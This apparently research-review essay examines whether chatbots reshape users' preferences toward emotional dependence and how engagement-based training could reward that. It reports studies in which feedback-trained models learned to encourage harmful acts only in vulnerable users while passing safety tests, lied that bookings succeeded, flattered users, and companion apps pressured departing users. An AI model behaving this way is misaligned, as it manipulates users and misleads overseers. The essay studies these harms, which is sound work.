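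Each term in the equation is the human confidant's rating on a quality minus the AI's, and its multiplier reflects how much that quality matters to people. Learning would change the ratings, while a change in taste would change the multipliers or the constant. Researchers could fit the equation before and after a month of chats to see which had changed, but the four-week trial did not collect these ratings.

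However, a chatbot can also mislead people, and a change of belief should count as learning only if the new belief is more accurate than the old one. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* cites Senate testimony from the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". A user who concludes from such messages that the chatbot knows him best has changed his mind without learning anything.

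Researchers have made a similar distinction for systems that recommend videos and posts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on how these systems can shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them.

### Are the new beliefs accurate?

In two of the shorter studies, people described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. The chatbot and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive.

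People had underestimated both the AI and strangers. Those who talked to the AI rated its support 1.07 points higher on a 7-point scale than they had expected. Those who talked to a stranger rated strangers 1.23 points higher on being non-judgmental. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the stranger group said they would choose an AI next time.

The paper's counts suggest that most of the gap between people who talked to AI and people who talked to a stranger comes from the second group, who seem to have become more willing to talk to a human again. The abstract instead emphasizes that talking to AI made people more willing to choose it again. Among people who then talked to the AI, 67.7% had chosen it beforehand, and the share choosing it rose by only about 2 points afterward. Among those who then talked to a stranger, 62.2% had chosen AI beforehand, and that share fell by about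 17 points. These before-and-after figures are approximate because the wording changed from "another participant" to "a human stranger" between the two questions.

This looks like learning, and in this case it shifted preferences towards people. Some participants had chosen the AI because they expected a stranger to judge them, and they found otherwise after five minutes with one.

How good a chatbot seems also depends on who is rating it. Among people who talked to a chatbot, those who had asked for an AI enjoyed the conversation more and found the chatbot more empathetic than those who had asked for a human, although an automated rater scored its replies as equally empathetic in both groups. Asking users how the chat felt is therefore not enough to check whether their beliefs about its quality are accurate.

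Learning is even harder to tell from influence when a chatbot agrees with everything. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal dilemmas four times a week with a version of GPT-4o instructed to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them. The rest had no chatbot. The topics often involved a doubtful decision, such as ending a friendship, so that agreement could do some harm.

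People usually preferred to get advice from friends and family, but the agreeable version of the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale (0.19 standard deviations) compared with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it is not evidence that the preference kept growing. We also can't tell from it how far people's preferences had moved from where they began, because the first survey asked about chatbots in general and later ones asked about the assigned chatbot.

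Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference. That feeling grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Users may have become better at explaining themselves. But the agreeable version had instructions to affirm their views, so feeling understood is weak evidence that it understood them. In a separate one-session study, people did not rate the agreeable version's information or practical advice significantly higher than the neutral version's.

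### What happens to conversations with people

If Ruth has only learned that a chatbot is a good listener, her opinion of her sister has no obvious reason to change. If she also starts to experience other people differently, that would suggest influence.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that after a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to be understood by someone they would normally confide in (0.18 standard deviations more than after the neutral version). They also felt less need to discuss the problem further. Over the three weeks, users of the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

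Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group happened to have worse friends. The chatbot also doesn't appear to have turned people against those they discussed. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, the agreeable version didn't make participants more likely to blame the other person in a conflict. The researchers think people were comparing their friends with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as understood as their friends did.

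I would not be certain that a comparison like that counts as influence.

Someone who discovers good coffee may enjoy instant coffee less because she now knows what better coffee tastes like. A user's growing preference for confiding in AI would be easier to call influence if her new standard rested on a mistake, such as taking constant agreement for understanding. Researchers could test people's expectations of how hard it is to talk to their confidant by asking them to talk to that person and then report how hard it was.

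Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also found that attitudes towards human advisers shifted. In their study, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for five days. The chatbot either had no information about them, had access to their earlier chats, or had a summary of a survey about their lives. People in the first two groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady.

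Everyone in that study used AI, so the fall may have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships. The comparison between chatbots is stronger evidence because people were assigned to them at random. People in the survey group ended up about 0.3 standard deviations more comfortable asking experts than people whose chatbot had no information about them. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file of facts feels more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person, but they did not test this.

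People can also come to need a chatbot less as they learn from it. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who used AI to help them communicate, those who found it helpful in their relationships tended to use it less over time because, they said, they had learned to communicate well on their own. One man said he was dating his girlfriend because of the AI's help.

### Breaks and second thoughts

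Taking the chatbot away for a while could help separate learning from influence. After two weeks without the chatbot, Ruth would still know that it gives sensible answers, but her impatience with her sister might fade once they were talking regularly again. The test isn't decisive, because a change in taste can also last.

Zhao and colleagues imposed a break like this, but they did not report whom people would confide in. Their results suggest asking participants more than once. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had given up AI for the longer period felt more competent and more autonomous than the comparison group, by 0.18 standard deviations each, though neither difference had been significant when the break ended.

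Researchers could also describe the change to users and ask whether they welcome it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. They had not been told that three weeks with such a chatbot had left other people less satisfied with their social lives. If most of them still chose it after hearing this, it would be harder to say that the chatbot had misled them.

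People whose standards have changed may approve of the change because they judge it by their new standards, so it would help to ask them beforehand as well whether they would want it. If Ruth says in January that she would hate to end up confiding in a chatbot instead of her sister, and says in March that she is glad she does, her approval in March is weaker evidence of learning than it seems.

### Does one choice lead to the next?

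*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, by four of the researchers behind the preference study, argues that small shifts like these build on one another. For example, someone asks a chatbot to help with a tense email and mentions that she is upset. The reply is kinder than she expected, so she brings it the next problem too. She then has fewer of the conversations that keep friendships going and gets less practice at them, which makes it harder to turn to people again.

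The evidence is best for the early steps. People think better of a chatbot's support after trying it, and a month of personal conversations made them more likely to say they would choose one. The later steps are largely untested. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reduction in time spent with others. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw others more often when they gave up AI, though most had used it mainly for practical tasks.

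Shi and colleagues define path dependence broadly, as the influence of past experiences or choices on later ones. By that definition, going back to a restaurant because the food was good is path-dependent. In a more worrying form of path dependence, two similar people could end up with different habits just because one of them happened to try a chatbot first. Ordinary learning should make their habits more alike as both find out what chatbots and friends are like.

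That only works if both users keep confiding in people as well as the chatbot. Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that her sister will judge her for failing a practice exam. Phoning her sister would correct that belief, but if the chatbot is good enough that Ruth never phones, she will keep believing it. She would then lose out even if her view of the chatbot were accurate and her tastes had not changed.

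The best reply is that many people have no one to call. In the online discussions covered by *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people often described turning to AI when they were isolated or found their existing support insufficient. Participants in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) valued having a listener that was easy to reach, confidential and not judgmental. Choosing a chatbot more often may be a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise have told nobody.

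This reply is convincing for those users, but they were probably a minority in the four-week trial, where about 82% of people initially said they would talk to a human. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that the agreeable chatbot's effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties. An average shift towards AI could therefore include both a gain for people who had nobody to talk to and a loss for people who had somebody.

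The two groups may need different things from a chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes that chatbots should encourage users to share their worries with a friend or a professional, and that regulators should limit how much chatbots remember between emotional conversations. The encouragement is a small burden for an isolated user, but a limit on memory could make her explain her situation again every night. The evidence that memory deepens attachment is also limited so far. Over five days, Akbulut and colleagues found that people whose chatbot remembered them felt no closer to it than people whose chatbot did not.

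## Can training on user feedback reward a chatbot for making users dependent?

Kirk and colleagues made their chatbot warm by steering it, and Ibrahim and colleagues made theirs agreeable by giving it instructions. Companies also shape their chatbots by training them to maximise a score. What counts towards the score and how far into the future the training maximises it determine whether the training rewards replies that make users dependent.

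### How looking further ahead can change the best reply

Call everything about Ruth that affects how she responds to the chatbot her state. It includes what she wants, what she believes, her mood and how attached she is. Each reply earns a reward, such as a thumbs-up, and may also change her state, which affects the rewards that later replies earn:

next state = T(current state, reply)

reward = R(current state, reply)

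total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H

T describes how replies change Ruth, usually with some randomness. The horizon, H, is the number of periods the total covers, and r₁ to r_H are the rewards in those periods. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and each period is a week, a thumbs-up next week is worth 90% of one this week. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever earns the highest total.

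Suppose the chatbot can talk to Ruth in one of two styles. In style A, it answers her and lets the chat end, and she gives 80% of the chats a thumbs-up. In style B, it always leaves a topic open for next time. She finds this slightly annoying and gives only 72% a thumbs-up, but each week she chats once more than the week before. The table shows the totals without discounting (γ = 1).

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
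|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A: chats | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Style A: total thumbs-ups so far | 8.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 |
| Style B: chats | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Style B: total thumbs-ups so far | 7.2 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 33.1 |

A scores higher over horizons of up to three weeks, but B scores higher over four. Discounting can put A ahead again. If γ is 0.9, B still scores higher over four weeks, by 28.1 to 27.5, but if γ is 0.5, A stays ahead however long the horizon is, even if Ruth adds a chat every week forever.

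B can win only because extra chats add to the total. If the developer used the average rating per chat instead, A would win at every horizon, 80% to 72%.

The total is also the same whether Ruth comes back because she has grown attached to the chatbot or because she has learned that it gives good answers.

### Short horizons can reward flattery

Training only on immediate reactions removes the reward for bringing Ruth back, but it can still reward flattery. Suppose the chatbot flatters her in a third style, C. She gives 90% of these chats a thumbs-up, but tires of them and has one fewer chat each week. The running totals of thumbs-up for C are 9.0, 17.1, 24.3 and 30.6. C therefore has the highest total at horizons of one to three weeks, and B has the highest at four weeks, so A is not the best style at any horizon.

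In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues give a similar example about clickbait. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward always recommends clickbait because people click on it, even though it erodes their trust and lowers later rewards. They note that YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid this problem.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would count against C. But if the company measured satisfaction by return visits, the change could favour B.

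Even a single reply can change the person who rates it. If a chatbot convinces Ruth that her business plan is brilliant and then asks her to rate the conversation, the rating comes from someone it has just convinced. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard training on human ratings resembles this, because raters judge replies after reading them. Kirk and colleagues found that immediate ratings also overstate how much people will go on liking a warm chatbot.

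### Which version of the user should decide?

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, so the system loses 100 points, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one it shows him afterward. Its total returns to zero after two steps, so if it plans any further ahead, its best strategy is to convert Bob, even though he initially wanted never to see such material.

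They prove a general result for a simple setting with no randomness, where a user has two possible states and can't change back. If the system can get more reward per step, on average, from the changed user than it ever could from the unchanged user, then changing the user is the best strategy over a long enough horizon. The theorem doesn't directly cover Ruth, who could presumably change back, but it shows that Bob's case doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

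Letting the original Bob judge everything, an obvious fix, can lock people into preferences they would have outgrown. If someone approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thinking when he starts using a therapy chatbot, a system trained on his initial preferences might keep encouraging them.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be very useful. Their most cautious rule allows a strategy only if every possible version of the user would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If a user would object in January to confiding in a chatbot instead of her sister, her approval in March would not be enough. But any disagreement between versions of a person can also rule out influence that would have helped them. For example, a therapy chatbot might be unable to treat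 anyone if it had to avoid everything its most reluctant client would object to.

### What training did to simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender system choosing content for users whose tastes could change. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. To test the effect of the time horizon, the researchers trained one version of the system to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period.

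The long-horizon system pulled users' tastes strongly towards one region, and the short-sighted one did so more weakly. The table shows how engaging the chosen content was by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random content.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes after random content |
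|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, also trained on the last two columns | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement, but with content that wouldn't originally have interested its users. Training it to satisfy users' other possible tastes as well largely fixed this. The researchers describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which a company that depends on engagement might not consider slight.

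The researchers deliberately created a setting in which shifting people's tastes would be rewarded, and their simulated users tended to adopt whatever tastes were convenient. The result therefore shows that training can find a way to earn reward by changing people if one exists, but not whether one exists with real users.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on positive and negative feedback from users that other language models simulated. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. The model's advice was almost entirely harmless at first, but within a few rounds of training it learned to encourage the harmful behavior.

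Real people in therapy often value hard truths, so the researchers next made only 2% of the users reward encouragement. These users' descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Training on user feedback can reward a chatbot for giving harmful encouragement only to vulnerable users, and this can be hard to notice. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary users give a thumbs-up to good advice 70% of the time and to harmful encouragement 10% of the time. Vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, give a thumbs-up to good advice 30% of the time and to harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets a thumbs-up 69.2% of the time. That rate falls to 11.6% if it encourages everyone, but rises to 70.4% if it encourages only the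 vulnerable users. A developer would see a gain of about one percentage point and might well take it for an ordinary improvement.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change in the model that targeted 2% of users. Safety training also helped little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. In another setting, a chatbot with a broken ticket-booking tool learned to tell users that their booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to filter such lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

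The vulnerable users in the therapy setting were dependent before the conversation began, so the chatbot exploited their dependence but didn't create it. Another setting comes closer to the full mechanism by simulating a short version of the loop, in which a reply changes what the user does and the change raises a later reward. The users in this setting were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. If the chatbot persuaded them, they enjoyed the activity and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. But the researchers had programmed the users to enjoy the activity, and they acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

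Most of this training used a horizon of only one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

### Chai's engagement experiments

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how it used engagement to choose replies. Its chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message, and a small model trained on past chats picked the one it predicted would be most engaging. This was not reinforcement learning, because the chatbot itself did not change.

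Chai gave separate groups of new users different versions of the small model and followed each group for 30 days. The table compares each version with a chatbot without the small model.

| What the model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
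| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative increases. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would raise that share to about 13%.

The training signals came from the next few moments of a chat, but training on them affected whether people were still using the app a month later. A developer can therefore increase long-term retention without training on it directly.

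The version that produced the longest conversations retained the fewest extra users, while the one that avoided replies people wanted to replace retained twice as many. People may have stayed because the chatbot annoyed them less. That explanation is less worrying than dependence, and it is plausible for an app built on GPT-J, a weak model even by 2023 standards. The paper doesn't report any measure of loneliness or dependence that could show which explanation is right.

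### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Style C in the example most closely matches the GPT-4o update. In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the new signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably made the problem worse.

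This explanation is plausible, but it is OpenAI's early assessment. The company's account doesn't compare two versions that differed only in the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused.

OpenAI's release process then missed the problem. It included no test for sycophancy and did not yet use the company's research on emotional reliance. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it changed the chatbot's written instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It has since said that problems with a model's personality can block a release even when user tests look good.

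Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported a rise in daily returns in a user test run after training. OpenAI's account does not suggest that the company had trained the model to bring people back.

### Do people reward replies that are bad for them?

Training on user feedback does harm only if users approve of harmful replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* by having 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic chatbot or one less inclined to take the person's side.

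People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, produced effects in the same direction.

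The chatbots were assigned at random, so this is good evidence that agreement raises both ratings and the stated wish to return. It is weaker evidence of the "dependence" in the title, because the researchers asked about trust and future use after one conversation, and someone can plan to use a chatbot again without being distressed at losing it.

Sharma and colleagues looked at ratings from Claude users and searched for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In some of these, people repeatedly asked what to text someone they were dating, and the chatbot supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had written.

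Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common severe problem, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But among conversations that users submitted as feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the harms measured received more thumbs-ups than the baseline.

There are less worrying explanations for that difference. People who let a chatbot make their decisions may give more thumbs-ups in general. The flagged conversations were also more often about topics like relationships and health, and a sympathetic reply about a break-up might be more likely to get a thumbs-up than a failed attempt to fix code.

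Sharma and colleagues' other test avoids both problems because it doesn't rely on users' ratings. They examined a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but on artificial prompts it sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for these harms. A chatbot trained on its scores could therefore learn some of the same habits. However, these harms are not the same as dependence, since someone who can't bear to lose a chatbot may still see the world accurately.

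Companion apps behave in ways that could more directly keep people online. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) collected 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the user and, after four replies from the app, sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In some, the chatbot implied that the user's departure would hurt it, while in others it pressed the user with questions or carried on as if nobody had said goodbye.

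The simulated user had barely got to know these chatbots, so a long relationship can't explain the replies. We can't tell from the replies alone whether they came from training on engagement, from the character's written instructions or from the fiction that language models learn from. Training on feedback doesn't always lead to such replies. When Han and colleagues trained models to earn hearts, the models said goodbye more often.

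### What developers say they optimise for

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It had begun reminding people to take breaks during long sessions, and said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. In the same statement, OpenAI predicted that people ChatGPT really helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". It didn't say whether the return visits it tracks are ever part of the reward in training.

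OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* cites record numbers of daily and weekly users as a sign of growth. Almost any company would want to report such figures, so reporting them isn't evidence that OpenAI trains its models to increase them.

Meta has been more open about wanting engagement, but the training signals its researchers describe, such as heart reactions, are more immediate than return visits.

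*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* goes further than this evidence in claiming that engagement incentives lead companies to train chatbots to be more flattering, and that this amplifies the shift towards confiding in AI. That may be true, but the four-week trial the paper relies on didn't compare training objectives.

Return visits can also shape a chatbot without entering the reward. Suppose a company tests five versions every month that happen to differ slightly in warmth, and releases the one with the most return visits. If warmth brings people back, the chatbot will tend to get warmer over the year, even though training never scored a reply on whether the user returned. This works like a very slow form of training that updates the chatbot once a month and counts return visits over the length of the test. A company could therefore truthfully say that it doesn't train for retention,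 even though its release decisions select for it.

### Which steps have evidence?

The table lists separately the steps by which training could come to reward dependence. "Built in" means the researchers wrote the step into their simulation, so the simulation is not evidence for it.

| Step | In simulations | In products or experiments with people |
|---|---|---|
| Training on user feedback changes how a chatbot replies | Shown by Williams and colleagues | Shown by Han and colleagues; probable in the GPT-4o update |
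| People approve of replies that may be bad for them | Built in | Shown for agreement by Cheng and colleagues; correlation in Sharma and colleagues |
| Choosing engaging replies brings people back | Not tested with chatbots | Shown by Irvine and colleagues |
| A chatbot's style makes people more attached to it | Not tested | Shown for warmth by Kirk and colleagues |
| The changed user earns the chatbot more reward later | Built in | Inferred |
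| Training learns to change the user for the sake of that later reward | Shown for a recommender and, over two steps, for a chatbot | Inferred |

If the last two steps hold, training would reward the chatbot for dependence itself. Both are reasonable inferences, since a user who hates to be without a chatbot will probably use it more. But the public evidence on products doesn't show that any company's training has produced a chatbot that exploits this link.

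Training can also make people dependent without those steps. If a developer trained a chatbot only on how much people enjoyed each chat, it would tend to become something like Kirk and colleagues' moderately warm chatbot, and users would become more attached as a side effect. This route is better supported because each step has some evidence from real people, though from different studies. It would also be harder to prevent, because removing return visits from the score would not affect it.

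## What study would show that a deployment objective is reshaping users?

None of the trials that measured loneliness, dependence or preferences varied the goal a model was trained towards. Fang and colleagues assigned voice and topic, Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed theirs how far to agree with people, and Zhao and colleagues removed access to AI. Studies by Han and colleagues and by Irvine and colleagues compared chatbots tuned towards different goals, but measured only what users did in the app.

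To show that a deployment objective is reshaping users, researchers would have to test a model trained on that objective. Evidence that training for return visits makes a chatbot warmer, and that warmth makes people want more AI companionship, would not be enough, because training changes many things at once. The same training might also make the model much better at explaining things, and a study of warmth alone could not predict the overall effect on users.

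### Training the models

The study would start with copies of one model and train them on different rewards.

| Version | What training rewards |
|---|---|
| Approval | A thumbs-up for the reply |
| Next-day return | A visit the following day |
| Four-week return | The number of days with a visit over the next four weeks |
| Task success | Whether the user got done what she came to do, as judged by someone else |

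Everything else would stay the same, including the written instructions, the safety training and the amount of feedback. The two return versions would differ only in their horizon, so comparing them would test the incentive model directly. If training favours replies that make people attached because attached people come back for weeks, the four-week version should affect users more than the other.

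Williams and colleagues found that long horizons are hard to train on, so the researchers would need to check that the four-week version brings people back more over four weeks. If it doesn't, finding no difference in users would only show that the training had failed.

Researchers would also need to train each version of the model several times, because two training runs with the same reward can produce somewhat different models by chance. With only one run per reward, a model that happened to encourage dependence could be mistaken for an effect of the objective, and recruiting more participants would not fix this.

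### Following the users

The researchers would randomly assign each adult to one version of the chatbot for six months and stop updating the models during that time. One randomly chosen group, the long-term holdout, would stay on the starting model with none of the extra training. Without this group, the researchers could miss a change that all four rewards had caused. An ordinary A/B test lacks a long-term holdout because the company soon gives the winning version to everyone, which ends the comparison.

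In the seventh month, everyone would switch to the same neutral model that nobody in the study had used before. Suppose Ruth has been chatting for ninety minutes a night with the four-week version, while similar people in the holdout chat for twenty. That gap may only mean that her chatbot is good at keeping a conversation going. If she drops to twenty minutes on the neutral model, the old chatbot was holding her attention but had not changed her much. If she still chats for an hour, Ruth herself has changed. The holdout has to switch too, so that every group goes through the disruption of a new chatbot.

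Everyone would then stop using chatbots for two weeks and answer a final survey three months later. The holdout matters here too, because in Zhao and colleagues' follow-up, both the two-week group and the group that gave up AI for just one day reported less problematic use than before the experiment. A researcher who had followed only the two-week group might have attributed the entire decline to the break.

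At each stage, the researchers would measure emotional dependence separately from dependence on the chatbot for tasks. They would ask participants to keep a daily diary of who they saw and spoke to, and would check the phone records of those who agreed. They could also offer everyone half an hour with either a trained human listener or a chatbot, and record which one they chose. At the start, they should also ask participants whether they would want to end up confiding in a chatbot.

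### Reading the results

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Users of the four-week version become more dependent, see people less and choose AI more often than users of the next-day version, and the gaps persist on the neutral model and after the break | The longer horizon reshaped users |
| Users of one version return more and finish more of their tasks, but the groups are alike in dependence and human contact | That version was more useful |
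| Users of one version chat more, but the gap closes once everyone has the neutral model | The version held people's attention without a lasting effect |
| Users of all four versions change in the same way, and the holdout doesn't | The extra training affected users, but the choice of reward didn't matter |
| Every group changes equally, including the holdout | Something other than the objective, such as chatbot use in general or the time of year |

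A lasting change in what users want from a chatbot would not be enough to show reshaping, because useful lessons also last. If Ruth discovers that a chatbot can quiz her on dental anatomy, she will want the neutral model to quiz her too. The evidence for reshaping would have to come from changes in her dependence and her contact with people, and it would be stronger if she had said in January that she didn't want those changes.

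A version could help people with their work and also leave them more dependent, in which case the researchers should report the two effects separately instead of combining them into one score.

### How many people it would take

For an average, such as a loneliness score, the usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold (p < 0.05, two-sided), and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The effect size, d, is measured in standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1, about the size Zhao and colleagues found, n is about 1,570. If 30% of participants drop out, the researchers need to enrol about 2,240 in each group, or about 11,200 across the four versions and the holdout.

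That assumes different training runs with the same reward affect people equally. If their effects had a standard deviation of just 0.05, a study with five runs for each reward would have at most a 55% chance of detecting the difference, instead of 80%.

A rare outcome needs far more people. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

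OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. To detect a rise to 0.20%, a study would need about 110,000 people in each group, which would give about 165 cases in one group and 220 in the other.

An imperfect detector would increase the required sample size further. If it found 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other people, the two groups would appear to have rates of 0.22% and 0.26%, and the study would need about 235,000 people in each. Recruiting heavy users could reduce the required sample size. If their rates were ten times higher, at 1.5% in one group and 2.0% in the other, about 10,800 people in each group would be enough. However, nobody has published the rate for heavy users.

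Researchers should decide in advance to count severe cases separately, even if looking only at averages would save money. If severe cases rose from 0.15% to 0.20% of users, there would be five more in every 10,000 people. If each of those five scored three standard deviations higher on dependence than before, the group's average would rise by only 0.0015 standard deviations, and a study of averages would need about 7 million people in each group to detect the change. The average could even improve while a few people got worse. This pattern is plausible because Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to treat 2% of users badly and everyone else well.

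Only a company whose chatbot has a very large number of users could run the bigger study. It could count cases among all the users in the trial and ask only a few thousand of them, chosen at random, to fill in the questionnaires and diaries.

### Would it be ethical?

The study would give some people a chatbot that the researchers suspect may make them dependent. The best argument for doing so is that companies already test and release chatbots based on engagement, usually without measuring dependence, so a careful trial may expose people to no more risk than ordinary use. That argument holds only if the chatbot is trained with rewards similar to those companies use or might soon use. Training a chatbot to be as addictive as possible to see what happens would be much harder to defend.

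Participants would need to give real consent, and accepting an app's terms of service isn't enough. The researchers could tell them that the versions differ in what their training rewarded, and that some may be harder to stop using, without saying which is which. The researchers would have to exclude children and people in crisis. Excluding everyone who seems vulnerable would be safer, but might leave out the people most likely to be harmed.

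The study needs a rule for when to intervene with a participant. For example, a clinician could contact anyone who scored above 4 out of 5 for emotional dependence in two consecutive surveys and offer them an early move to the neutral model. These moves would make a harmful version look safer because its worst-affected users would stop using it, so the researchers should count each early move as an outcome and analyze those participants in their original groups.

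The trial also needs a rule for ending a version. An independent board could check the results on dates fixed in advance, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If the versions were equally safe and the board stopped the trial the first time p fell below 0.05, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping by mistake over five evenly spaced checks. A stricter threshold for the early checks fixes this. For severe harms, the board might reasonably accept more false alarms, because ending a harmless version early loses only some data.

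The end of the study could itself hurt people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes users who grieved for AI companions much as people grieve for other people, and concludes that no platform has deliberately designed for the end of such a relationship. Researchers should at least tell participants the date of the switch when the study begins.

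### When a company changes the chatbot for everyone

Outside researchers can't run that trial, but they can watch what happens when a company suddenly changes its product. Such a change can be a natural experiment, which is an event that researchers don't control and that changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to how they were doing.

Replika's February 2023 update is a good example. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the company abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. Adult subscribers outside Italy lost it too, and some felt romantically rejected. Since a regulator prompted the change, its timing had nothing to do with how attached any particular user had become that month.

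OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026 (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes a second round of protests before the retirement, partly over the newer model's colder personality.

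OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people had been attached to the model, because people who didn't pay had lost the option months earlier, and some of those who kept choosing it may just have liked its prose. The percentage also makes the group sound tiny, but 0.1% of 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people.

In the largest study of these changes, De Freitas and his colleagues at Harvard analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after the Replika update and the release of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users of both described their chatbot as "gone" or as having turned into someone else. Among the posts expressing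 loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with phrases like "can't cope".

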